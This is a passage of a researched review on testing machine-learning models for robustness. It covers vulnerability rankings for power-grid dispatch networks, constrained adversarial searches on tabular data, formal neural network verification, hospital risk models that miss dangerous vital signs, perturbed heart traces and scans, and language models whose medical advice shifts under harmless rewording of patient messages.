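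The values also depend on the baseline. For the same model and case, raising each sensor's baseline from 0.40 to 0.80 lowers the camera's value from 0.26 to 0.06 and the laser's from 0.24 to 0.04. Twenty features form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of these groups. Wang and colleagues similarly object that two related methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients, highlight influential features but provide no guarantees about where the decision changes.

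### Important inputs that other measurements protect

An important feature has a large effect on the output, and a fragile feature is an important one whose value can also change by accident, by a realistic amount, without anyone noticing. Age weighs heavily in many medical risk scores, but hospitals know a patient's age exactly, so errors in it hardly ever flip a decision.

A feature can also be safe because other inputs would expose an error in it. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (Chowdhury, Li and Wang, 2026) studies this in electricity grids. Grid operators regularly calculate how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the network. This calculation, called optimal power flow, is slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it. The inputs are the power demands at the grid's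 junctions, or buses, and the outputs are the generators' settings.

Chowdhury and colleagues first computed each input's Shapley value for this dispatch network. They then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the demand figures and reconstruct them. It learns which demands normally rise and fall together, so a false figure that breaks the pattern stands out. The Shapley values for the autoencoder show how strongly each input affects the reconstruction, and the researchers use them as a measure of how easily a detector would notice an error. Their vulnerability score divides one value by the other:

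V_i = φ_i(dispatch) / φ_i(autoencoder)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory's demand has a dispatch value of 0.30 and an autoencoder value of 0.60, and a village's demand has values of 0.12 and 0.04. An ordinary importance ranking puts the factory first. But the ratio of dispatch value to autoencoder value is 0.5 for the factory and 3 for the village, so an operator with money for one extra meter should put it in the village.

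The researchers checked the ranking on 5,000 operating states not used in training. For each input, they measured how far an error that a detector would miss could shift the dispatch. They did this with six kinds of detector and compared the most vulnerable inputs with those at the top of each ranking. The three test systems are standard grid models. The figures below are averages over the six detectors.

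| System | Inputs | Match in top 10%: ordinary Shapley | Match in top 10%: ratio | Match in top 20%: ordinary Shapley | Match in top 20%: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 30-bus | 44 | 47% | 80% | 63% | 87% |
| IEEE 57-bus | 84 | 24% | 87% | 32% | 88% |
| IEEE 118-bus | 198 | 21% | 73% | 24% | 75% |

A random ranking would match about 10% of the top tenth and 20% of the top fifth. On the largest system, ordinary importance scores were little better than chance at finding the most vulnerable fifth of inputs. The result for the smallest system is less certain because its top tenth contains only five inputs, so one extra match adds 20 percentage points.

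One of the six detectors was an autoencoder of the same kind as the one in the ratio, which could have inflated the method's results, but the ratio did nearly as well with the two detectors that were not autoencoders. A more serious limitation, which Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, is that the check changed one input at a time, so it would miss a faulty data link that corrupts several meters together. A ratio can also overrate trivial inputs. An input with values of 0.02 and 0.001 scores 20, far above the village, although it barely affects the dispatch.

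When nothing cross-checks a model's inputs, the model can be fragile to changes in the features that most influence its output. In *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, Zilouchian, Chavez and Koch (2026) altered an intrusion detector's five most influential features, and its precision-recall score fell from 0.998 to 0.615.

### Searching within feasible limits

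A search program looks for changes that flip the decision by trying many changes and keeping those that move the score towards the threshold. To rank the features, the tester varies one feature or one linked group at a time and records the smallest change that flips the decision, in units of normal error. For the brake, a search that is allowed to alter both sensor readings soon finds the case where both are 0.40.

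A search for the features that most easily change the output is informative only if it is confined to cases that could occur. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes limits on which features can change, limits on the values each can take, and relationships between features. Researchers enforce the relationships least often, in 28 of the studies reviewed, probably because they are the most complex. In 14 studies, researchers wrote the rules by hand from domain knowledge.

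These limits rule out most imaginable changes. Ten yes-or-no columns recording which of ten wards a patient is in have 1,024 combinations, but only ten are possible because exactly one column must be "yes". Of the six ways to order the lowest, median and highest heart rates of the past hour, only one is possible. Equations from physical laws also rule out changes. In a power grid, generation must equal demand plus losses, so once a tester has chosen all but one of the figures, the last is fixed.

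*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) explains that a program can handle such rules by turning each one into a penalty. For the rule that the lower blood pressure reading must not exceed the upper one, the penalty could be zero while the rule holds and grow with the size of the violation. The program then searches for a small change to the input that changes the prediction and brings the total penalty to zero. The paper also tests the model on unchanged data as a control, to separate the effect of the changes from errors the model would have made anyway.

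In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) extracted rules automatically from a bank's customer records and checked them against four rules that two members of the team had identified in earlier work. One of the four is a matter of logic: if the bank has never contacted a customer before, the outcome of the previous contact must be "unknown". Another is that every administrative employee has a secondary education. All the test records fit this rule, but it is only a pattern in one dataset, and a tester who enforced it would reject the record of a real administrator with a degree.

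With more automatic rules, the program rejected more impossible records but also more real ones. With 5,000 rules, it accepted 88.3% of real records and rejected 75.1% of impossible ones. With 3.5 million, it rejected every impossible record but accepted only 14.4% of real ones.

### Tabular tests with and without limits

Silva and colleagues ran the same search on their intrusion detector twice, with and without limits on the values in each column. The search changed 42.9% of the predictions with limits and 81.8% without them. The changes made without limits came mostly from impossible records. Columns that should contain only 0 or 1 reached values as high as 247,739.

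Unconstrained tests can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. The researchers' software discounts impossible records, which reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. It then computes a robustness score from 0 to 100. The model scored 83 in the unconstrained tests, or 73 if only the most damaging ones counted. In the constrained tests it scored 65, or 13 in the worst case.

That last comparison is not quite fair, because only the constrained set included a search designed for tabular data, the one that changed 89.2% of predictions. By the researchers' formula, the worst-case score would have been about 55 without that search. So a good part of the gap comes from using a search that suits the data rather than from the constraints.

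A flip is not always an error. The permitted changes included switching a connection's protocol, and a connection with a different protocol may be a different kind of traffic. The limits covered only the format of each column, with links between columns left for future work.

Two studies from 2025 did include rules that link columns. In a test on web pages, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that only 3.3% of the altered records from an ordinary gradient-based search obeyed the rules extracted from the data, compared with 77.7% from a search that respected each column's type and altered few columns. After the researchers adjusted the records to fit the rules, 67.1% of those from the first search and 87.6% of those from the second still changed the model's decision. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) used six linking rules and similarly found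 that constrained changes lowered accuracy about as much as unconstrained ones. The next-best method broke the rules roughly ten times as badly as the paper's own.

Realistic limits rule out most candidate changes to the input, but enough harmful ones can remain to make a model unsafe. When a search finds no harmful changes, the model may be stable or the search may be weak. On Silva and colleagues' detector, different constrained searches changed from 0% to 89.2% of the predictions.

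### How formal verification works

Formal verification removes this doubt, because it covers every input in a region, including the infinitely many that nobody tries. For a model f, a region X of inputs and a condition ψ on the output, a verifier has to establish that

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

If each of the emergency brake's readings may fall by up to 0.15, the camera reading stays between 0.75 and 0.90 and the laser reading between 0.73 and 0.88. The higher of the two is always at least 0.75, so the brake stays on. If each reading may fall by up to 0.25, the higher one can drop to 0.65, and the verifier returns the camera reading 0.65 and the laser reading 0.63 as a counterexample.

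A neural network involves many thousands of such steps. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual approach, which in its simplest version passes a range for each value from layer to layer. This is fast, but the ranges become too wide. For example, if inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, a unit that computes x₁ + x₂ and another that computes x₁ − x₂ each have outputs between −2 and 2. If the next unit adds those outputs, the method gives a range from −4 to 4. But x₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. If the safety limit were 3, the method could not confirm that the network stays within it, although it does.

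Better methods bound each value above and below by linear functions of the original inputs. If these bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When the sign of a unit's input is uncertain, the verifier can consider the positive and negative cases separately, since the unit is linear in each. Twenty uncertain units can produce more than a million cases, though good bounds settle most of them early. Verification is NP-complete for such networks, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially.

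A verifier that never splits may return "unknown", but its proofs are valid if it works correctly. One that splits until it has an answer is complete, meaning that it would settle every case given unlimited time.

For a stop sign, Wang and colleagues' program first ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards one dangerous misreading, such as "60 kph". It then looks for the largest group of top-ranked pixels for which it can prove that changing them by a set amount won't cause the misreading. In an example with 16 features, it checks the top 16 and the top 8, and both fail. The top 4 pass, and after two more checks it settles on the top 5. Halving the search interval each time keeps the number of computationally demanding proofs low. The guarantee holds only while all the other pixels stay fixed.

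### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports how 13 tools performed on standard hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track contained 3,373 cases, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. A basic tool, meant to show what a non-expert can achieve, settled 1,551.

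The smallest networks had about 100 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Between them in size was a five-input network for aircraft collision avoidance. The 94% is weak evidence about the largest networks, because the largest one accounts for only 18 cases, and some of those change a single pixel. Two image classifiers were based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but they had at most 76,000 parameters, while language models have billions. They were also right on only about 60% of ordinary images.

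Factors other than size also limit verification. In a separate run, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 cases from six networks that classify small images. It ran out of time on 5% of all cases and 14% of those from the hardest network, even though the developers had trained all six networks to be robust. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured peak memory use of about 27 gigabytes for a network with 4,096 inputs and a single very wide layer, and halved it by splitting the work between two graphics processors. In deeper networks, doing this made the bounds much looser.

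Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from an unfinished new entry, so it makes sense to check an important proof with a second tool.

Even a correct proof depends on the input region the tester chose. The competition includes networks that predict power dispatch, with up to 402 inputs, and the verifier has to show that errors in demand cannot push the predicted settings too far beyond the grid's physical limits. The researchers who proposed this task concede that their changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws, so a counterexample might describe a grid that cannot exist.

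A new version of the competition's standard format, released in 2026, makes such cases easier to exclude because testers can now write arithmetic rules that link variables. They can also compare two runs of the same network, which a rule such as "more potassium must not lower the risk score" requires. Every task in the main track comes in the new format, but some tools still had to use the old one when they did not support a construct in the new one.

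## Vital signs, heart traces and medical images

Intensive care is a good place to test models for under-sensitivity, because doctors have published ranges for vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and largely agree on which values are dangerous. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) used such ranges to build 177,507 artificial patients, then checked whether models that predict death in hospital gave these patients high risk scores. By their count, the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries.

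### Building patients with dangerous vital signs

The main comparison was between three models trained on MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. The subset used to predict hospital deaths contains 21,139 intensive-care stays with 17 types of measurement taken over 48 hours, and 13.2% of these patients died. The first model was a logistic regression that received summaries of each measurement, such as its mean and minimum. The second was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads the values hour by hour. The third, a channel-wise LSTM, processes each measurement separately before combining them. A risk score above 0.22 counted as an alarm.

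The researchers started with five real patients who had survived and had healthy, steady values. They moved one vital sign into a dangerous range for the whole 48 hours, with some random variation from hour to hour, and left the rest of the record unchanged. This produced 7,075 cases. Changing two signs gave another 42,500, and changing more gave 126,950. They counted a model as correct if it raised the alarm.

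| Model | Right with one dangerous sign | Right with several |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Logistic regression did so badly with several signs because each of its inputs can push the score in only one direction, so it can assign a higher risk to high blood pressure or to low blood pressure, but not to both. Thirteen of the 17 measurements had mostly negative effects on the score, and when the researchers raised six vital signs to dangerous levels together, the predicted risk fell in every case.

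The channel-wise LSTM barely responded when only one vital sign was abnormal. It predicted an average risk of 0.05 for very rapid breathing and a risk of at most 0.08 for a body temperature below 34 °C. It did much better when several signs were abnormal, probably because it had more evidence. Of the three models, only the LSTM raised its risk score for both very high and very low systolic pressure.

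A transformer responded more strongly than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. Giving deaths more weight in training and adding artificial examples of them helped little. Both methods rely on the deaths already in the data, and few of those patients had extreme values.

### A coma score that moves the risk the wrong way

The Glasgow Coma Scale measures consciousness with three scores: 1 to 4 for eye opening, 1 to 6 for movement and 1 to 5 for speech. Lower scores are worse. A movement score of 1 means that the patient does not move even in response to pain, while 3 means that the limbs bend abnormally. The channel-wise LSTM gave these risks to two artificial patients who differed only in movement:

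| Eyes | Movement | Speech | Predicted risk of death | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.01 | no |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.58 | yes |

The risk score rises by 0.57 when movement improves from 1 to 3, although it should fall or stay the same. Neither score is close to the threshold of 0.22, and adjusting the threshold would not help because any value low enough to flag the sicker patient would also flag the healthier one. If the network reacted in the same way to a change over time, the alarm would switch off when a patient's movement worsened from 3 to 1.

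The ordinary LSTM made similar mistakes, but logistic regression gave every severe injury a risk of at least 0.3. Pias and colleagues suggest that simpler models may suit such scores better. The difference may also be explained by how they prepared the data. They gave logistic regression the scores as numbers, but for the neural networks they turned each category into a separate 0/1 input, which removes the order of the scores. The networks therefore had to learn from examples that a score of 1 is worse than a score of 3.

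Someone who speaks coherently can nearly always move on request, so a doctor who saw a speech score of 5 with a movement score of 1 would suspect paralysis or a typing error. The training data is unlikely to have included many such patients. The example shows that the network can react in the wrong direction, but not that it often does so on a ward.

### How much the 66% proves

Nearly all the artificial patients are variants of the same five records, with about 35,000 variants of each. These variants are enough to map a model's response around those five people, but they show little about how the response differs from patient to patient.

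The labels are a bigger problem. Two doctors reviewed 18 cases, and the researchers inferred the other 177,489 labels from published ranges. They expected an alarm whenever a vital sign stayed in a dangerous range. But a patient with persistently high blood sugar and otherwise normal values may well have less than a 22% chance of dying, in which case the model was right not to raise an alarm.

The same difficulty is easier to see in the study's tests of breast cancer models. The researchers expected a network that predicted five-year survival to give a warning even for tumours smaller than 20 mm. When they changed only the tumour size, it gave no warning at any size. That is worrying for tumours larger than 50 mm, but less clearly so for small ones, because most women with small tumours live longer than five years.

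The wrong-way results are stronger evidence than the 66% because they don't depend on these labels. The coma patient who cannot move should not get the lower score, and we can tell this without knowing either patient's true risk.

Unusual combinations of values also make the test harder. Pias and colleagues measured the distance between the training data and the cases with several changed signs at 33.4, compared with 12.4 for an ordinary test set. In a real patient, a dangerous breathing rate would usually come with other changes, such as a faster pulse, which would give the model more information. The researchers acknowledge the distance but argue that such patients could arrive at any hospital and that a model should not fail on them.

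A separate test had better labels. It used 12 patients who grew steadily worse, and doctors confirmed that all 12 deserved an alarm. The three models raised one in 16 of 36 checks (44%). The LSTM did best, catching eight of the 12, but the researchers had created the cases by following that model's gradients towards its alarm threshold. Its average scores for the cases it caught were 0.22 or 0.23, only just above that threshold.

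The models were also small research benchmarks, not hospital products; the LSTM had 7,569 parameters. Virginia Tech's announcement, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, went too far in stating that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if current models were used. The test included no hospital patients or commercial alarms.

### Later tests of the direction of response

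Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tested directly whether predicted risk changes in the right direction when an input changes. They trained three models on a heart disease dataset and applied five rules to 61 test patients. One rule was that a larger ST depression, a sign on a heart trace of poor blood supply to the heart, must not lower the predicted risk. The models broke this rule for 77% to 87% of patients, despite AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90.

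These rates seem too high for models that rank patients so well, and reversed labels may explain them. About 46% of the patients in the original dataset have heart disease, but Wu and colleagues report 54.5%. That is close to the share of healthy patients, and a widely copied version of the file uses 1 for "healthy". If they used that version, their models predicted health, and the scores should have fallen as the readings got worse. The direction rules would then have exposed the reversed labels, not the kind of error the researchers had in mind. The AUC could not have revealed the reversal, because a model trained and tested on reversed labels scores just as well.

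The violation rates also depend on the tolerance. In the logistic regression, ST depression had a negative weight, so raising it lowered every patient's risk. The reported rate is 86.9% rather than 100% because Wu and colleagues ignored drops of 0.01 or less. They have drafted 12 further rules for intensive care but have not yet tested models with them.

*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) found that a model for organ transplants wrongly raised its survival predictions for some patients after a cancer diagnosis. Since the model estimates how badly a patient needs an organ, the error would lower the priority of people with cancer.

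Language models have done better at predicting the direction of change, but still not well. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) changed one vital sign at a time in 1,001 notes on intensive-care patients, for example raising a heart rate from 89 to 120. They asked eight language models from 2024 and 2025 for the risk of death before and after each change. With the full notes, the predicted risk moved in the expected direction 67% of the time on average. When they cut the notes down to vital signs and basic facts about the patient, this rose to 88%. They suspect that other information in the full notes dilutes the effect of the vital signs.

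Averages again hide some of the individual errors. With full notes, the average risk estimate from five of the eight models rose correctly with every step in severity, but 27% to 35% of their individual responses did not move in the right direction. Accuracy was even less informative. On the shortened notes, GPT-OSS-120B was 93% accurate and had an F1 score of 0.48. A model that predicted survival for everyone would get the same scores, because 93% of the patients survived.

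Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. The severity scale treats a systolic pressure of 125 as worse than one of 95, which makes sense for a healthy adult at a check-up, but in intensive care 125 is usually more reassuring.

*Vital Trace* (2026) describes a test that starts with the records of real sick patients and makes their vital signs healthier. For instance, if a patient's oxygen saturation is below 92%, the tester raises it to 95% and checks that the predicted risk falls. This avoids the unrealistic case of one deadly value in an otherwise healthy record. But the edited records can also be unrealistic if only one sign improves.

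### Deliberate changes to heart traces

Research on heart traces began with over-sensitivity to deliberate changes. In the best-known experiment, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting atrial fibrillation in recordings from a single pair of electrodes.

Standard attack methods add small square steps to the trace, which no heart produces. To avoid this, Han and colleagues smoothed the change while searching for it:

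x_adv = x + (1/m) Σ θ ⊛ K_i

Here x is the original trace and θ is the change that the program adjusts to mislead the network. The operation ⊛ replaces each point of θ with a weighted average of its neighbours, using the weights in K_i. The researchers averaged five such smoothings (m = 5), the widest covering 19 points.

After the attack, the network misclassified 74% of the traces it had previously classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered traces with their originals and judged that an average of 246.5 pairs showed the same diagnosis. They identified the altered trace 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, but 95% of the time when the standard method was used.

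Han and colleagues also added random noise to the altered traces and smoothed them again. For 87.6% of the attacked traces, the new versions still misled the network, so the harmful changes cover a fairly wide region around a trace. The researchers added the noise only after a search had found that region, so the result does not show that noise alone would cause the misreading.

To use this method, an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the network and a way to alter the signal before the program reads it. Han and colleagues suggest motives such as insurance fraud and manipulated drug trials. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* points out that researchers can compute a single pattern that misleads a network when added to any input. Using such a pattern can be easier than attacking each patient separately. The 2019 paper mentions the Apple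 Watch as a reason for concern, but Han and colleagues did not test it or any other device on sale.

### Noise, drift and misplaced electrodes

Ordinary conditions can disturb a recording without any attack. According to the review *From wrist to heart*, movement and poor electrode contact can increase false alarms from wearable recorders.

*TRACE* (2026) tested recent networks on 12-lead heart traces with three simulated faults: random noise, two missing leads, and a slow drift of the baseline. Among models trained in the same way, only drift changed the ranking. Under drift, F1 scores ranged from 23 to 49 out of 100 on one collection of traces and from 25 to 50 on another. A hospital that chose a model by its results on clean traces could therefore get one that performs poorly under drift.

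Misplaced electrodes are harder to simulate. *LVCG* (2026) simulated them by changing the angles a model uses for the electrodes' views of the heart. Moderate changes hardly affected performance, but the study did not use recordings from patients whose electrodes were actually misplaced. Swapped cables are easier to simulate because they only rearrange the signals. For a test of AiTiALVSD, a program for detecting a weak heart muscle, *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* lists 24 possible cable arrangements. Only 12 produce different traces, since swapping the two leg electrodes, for example, changes nothing.

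In the Tokyo study, Hamada and colleagues physically moved the electrodes and tested a commercial device, the Fukuda Denshi FCP-9900Ai. They made a standard recording of each of 30 people, then recorded them under 11 other conditions and compared each resulting risk level with the one from the standard recording. The table shows the agreement for eight of these conditions as weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and large differences in risk level count more than small ones.

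| Second recording | Agreement with the first |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed, about 15 minutes later | 0.47 |
| Chest electrodes one rib space higher | 0.47 |
| Chest electrodes one rib space lower | 0.33 |
| Right arm electrode moved to the torso | 0.35 |
| All limb electrodes moved to the torso | 0.69 |
| Deep breathing | 0.59 |
| Gripping with the hands | 0.55 |
| Interference from electrical devices | 0.51 |

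The first row, where nothing changed, is the baseline for the others. Agreement was 0.51 under electrical interference but no better in the baseline, so this figure does not show that interference upsets the program. Moving the chest electrodes made large jumps more frequent, but with only 30 people the uncertainty is wide. The 95% interval for the unchanged repeat alone runs from 0.07 to 0.77.

*Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood*, a later study with the same device, lists this variability among its limitations. The study used one trace per patient, so it could not measure how many patients would have received a different risk level on a second recording.

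### Scans from different machines

Medical images raise the same two questions, and each needs a different kind of experiment. An attack alters chosen pixels to find the worst case for one network, while a new scanner changes contrast, sharpness and noise across the whole image without targeting any network. It is worth testing both, because training Mouton and colleagues' networks, described earlier, to ignore invisible patterns made them less accurate on ordinary tissue slides but more accurate on degraded ones.

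The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models that estimated how aggressive prostate cancers were, based on 5,478 MRI examinations at 13 European centres. When researchers trained the models on images from one scanner manufacturer or protocol and tested them on images from another, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. For example, a model that had ranked 80 out of 100 pairs of patients correctly would then rank 75 correctly.

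Part of that loss may come from differences between patients rather than scanners. Hospitals with different machines also treat different patients, and a model can do worse because the cancers differ. The AUC also doesn't show how many patients would have received a different result on another scanner. To find the flip rate for a change of scanner, a hospital would have to examine the same people on both machines.

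According to Borra and colleagues, computed tomography (CT) models are highly sensitive to several factors, including the reconstruction kernel, a software setting that makes the image sharper or smoother. This sensitivity is easy to test because software can apply two kernels to the same raw data, producing two images of one patient without a second dose of radiation. The radiation dose and the timing of the contrast agent also affect these models, but they are harder to vary because both are fixed when the patient is scanned.

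Some changes to an image come from clinical practice rather than from an attacker or a scanner. Pias and colleagues cite a study of a skin cancer network whose output depended too heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around a mole. A dermatologist could have predicted that these marks would appear in photographs, and more often around moles that already look suspicious.

Software can also give more consistent results than experts when an examination is repeated. *Fully automated analysis of cardiotoxicity surveillance echocardiograms* compared the two on repeated heart ultrasounds from patients being monitored for heart damage caused by treatment. Both estimated the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. In 48 examinations with good images, the software's two estimates typically differed by 3.4 percentage points and the experts'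 by 6.4. Only 12 examinations had poorer images, too few to establish a difference. These figures measure repeatability, not whether the software would detect a failing heart.

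## Patient messages and clinical notes read by language models

Researchers test a language model that reads patients' messages or clinical notes by making edits they expect to be harmless and checking whether the model's advice changes. They misspell a word, add spaces, make the patient sound more worried, change "she" to "he", or replace the generic name ibuprofen with the brand name Advil. They have to judge which edits are harmless because a sentence has no measured error, unlike a potassium result, whose normal variation a laboratory can measure.

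Sentences with similar wording can differ in meaning, for example when a negation or decimal point is misplaced. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used software to replace medical terms with the terms it scored as most similar. Some of the edits the paper presents as harmless do preserve meaning, such as "five mg" for "5 mg", but at least two change it in ways a doctor would notice. One replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". Another rewrites a doctor's recommendation to start insulin immediately as "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy", so that "immediately" describes when the doctor makes the recommendation instead of when the insulin should start.

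### Nine edits to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested nine kinds of edit on GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They used 61 cases in which a cancer patient had a question for their doctor and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases in which gender matters medically. From each reply, another language model extracted three pieces of advice: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

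To allow for the models' randomness, the researchers also reran the unedited messages. The table shows how much more often the advice changed after an edit than after a rerun, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Self-care | Visit | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
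| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A colourful tone, which adds words such as "wow" and "really", had the largest effect. But a small language model made the gender and tone edits, and it may have changed more than the researchers asked for. Its colourful messages were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. The study's best evidence of over-sensitivity comes from the other five edits, which were made with simple text-replacement rules. These rules leave little room for a change of meaning, yet the edits still moved the self-care advice by 5 to 7 points.

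Many of the changed answers recommended less care. Switches to self-care rose by about 5 percentage points on average, and switches to self-care that were wrong, judged against clinicians' answers, rose by about 4. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so other answers must have improved. Extra spaces also led to about 7 percentage points more errors for women than for men.

In a separate test, the same models had to name the disease in 1,333 exam-style cases. Each of the seven edits used there lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The average loss was about the same whether the models read the whole case at once (7.5 points) or learned about it in a conversation with a simulated patient (7.6 points).

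### Separating an edit from ordinary variation

Suppose a model recommends self-care in 80% of its replies to one message. Two runs on that message then disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If extra spaces lower the share to 50%, a run on the original and a run on the edited message disagree 50% of the time, 18 points more than two runs on the original. But if the spaces raise the share to 90%, a run on each version disagrees only 26% of the time, 6 points less than two runs on the original, even though the edit changed how often the model recommends self-care.

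Rerunning only the original, as Gourabathina and colleagues did, can therefore hide some effects. A tester can avoid this by running both versions several times. If p and q are the shares of runs that recommend self-care before and after the edit, then

disagreement between versions − average disagreement within a version = (p − q)²

In the example with 90%, runs disagree 32% of the time within the original and 18% within the edited version, an average of 25%. Runs disagree 26% of the time between the two versions, so the difference is 1%, or 0.1². This difference is zero only if the edit has no effect on the share. With enough runs, comparing 80% with 90% directly is simpler still.

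A measure of spread can also be mistaken for a measure of variation between runs. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* ran five models ten times on each question. It reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest accuracy, 87%, and the lowest variability, a standard deviation of 0.34. But if each answer is scored 1 or 0, an accuracy of 87% always gives a standard deviation of √(0.87 × 0.13) ≈ 0.34. The other four models' standard deviations also follow from their accuracy, within rounding. A model whose answers to every question change between runs could therefore have the same standard deviation as one whose answers never change.

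A change in accuracy does not measure how many answers a model changes. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of perturbation. Accuracy fell less for Qwen (6 points) than for GPT-4.1 Nano (8 points) because Qwen more often switched from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect accuracy.

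### Doctors as the yardstick

The September 2026 follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five models with practising physicians. Gourabathina and colleagues started with 1,954 cases and used GPT-4o to swap or remove gender or to make the tone colourful or uncertain, which produced 6,232 scenarios including the originals. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience gave 7,356 assessments covering 2,454 of the scenarios. They answered the same three questions about self-care, visits and resources.

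Three physicians judged each of these scenarios, and none saw two versions of the same case. Their majority vote on the original version counted as the right answer for every version. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer, so one unusual run had little influence.

The last column of the table gives the average change in accuracy over the four kinds of rewrite. It includes only cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite.

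| | Accuracy on original cases | Change on stable cases, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

GPT-4o did slightly better than the clinicians on the original cases but lost 10.11 points when the tone became colourful. The edit added at most one or two words such as "really" or "very" per sentence. Clinicians also lost about 5 points on the same two sets of patient messages, but much of that loss may come from the scoring. On the originals, each doctor's own answer was one of the three votes that set the right answer. On the rewrites, other doctors' votes had set it, so scores would tend to fall even if the rewrite had no effect. On the Reddit posts, clinicians lost nearly as much, 4.4 points, when only the patient's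 gender changed. GPT-4o had no vote, so this scoring difference does not explain its loss.

The clinicians' +0.8 on stable cases is weak evidence that doctors are steadier than models, because the researchers selected these cases for having no change in the doctors' majority answer, which almost guarantees a result near zero. The models' losses are more informative, because a panel of doctors had given the same advice for both versions. DeepSeek lost 19.5 points on the question about tests and other resources, and Qwen lost 16.3 points on the question about visits.

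MedGemma's small loss is not reassuring, because giving every patient the most common answer would score about 84% to 85%, well above MedGemma's 74.2% and above DeepSeek's 78.1%.

It is unclear how closely the doctors agreed. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, of 0.81 to 0.87. But if individual doctors matched their panel's majority 90.5% of the time, the panels must have split two to one on about 28% of questions. With that many splits, alpha cannot exceed about 0.62. The researchers must have calculated one of the figures differently from the way the paper describes.

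Two examples from the paper show that the same kind of rewrite can lead models to recommend too much care or too little. In one, a patient with stomach pain blames a spicy lunch. When the message was rewritten to make the patient sound less certain, all five models began recommending a test or other resource, which the doctors considered unnecessary for both versions. In the other, a cancer patient has had pain and difficulty swallowing for a week and asks whether it is a side effect. The rewrite added only "some" before the symptom and "likely" before "a side effect". Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit and tests, while the doctors still wanted both.

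Across all cases, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the messages often made this worse. The 2025 study had found a tendency towards less care. The two studies used different models and different rewriting software, so neither tendency seems to be general.

### When people react more than models

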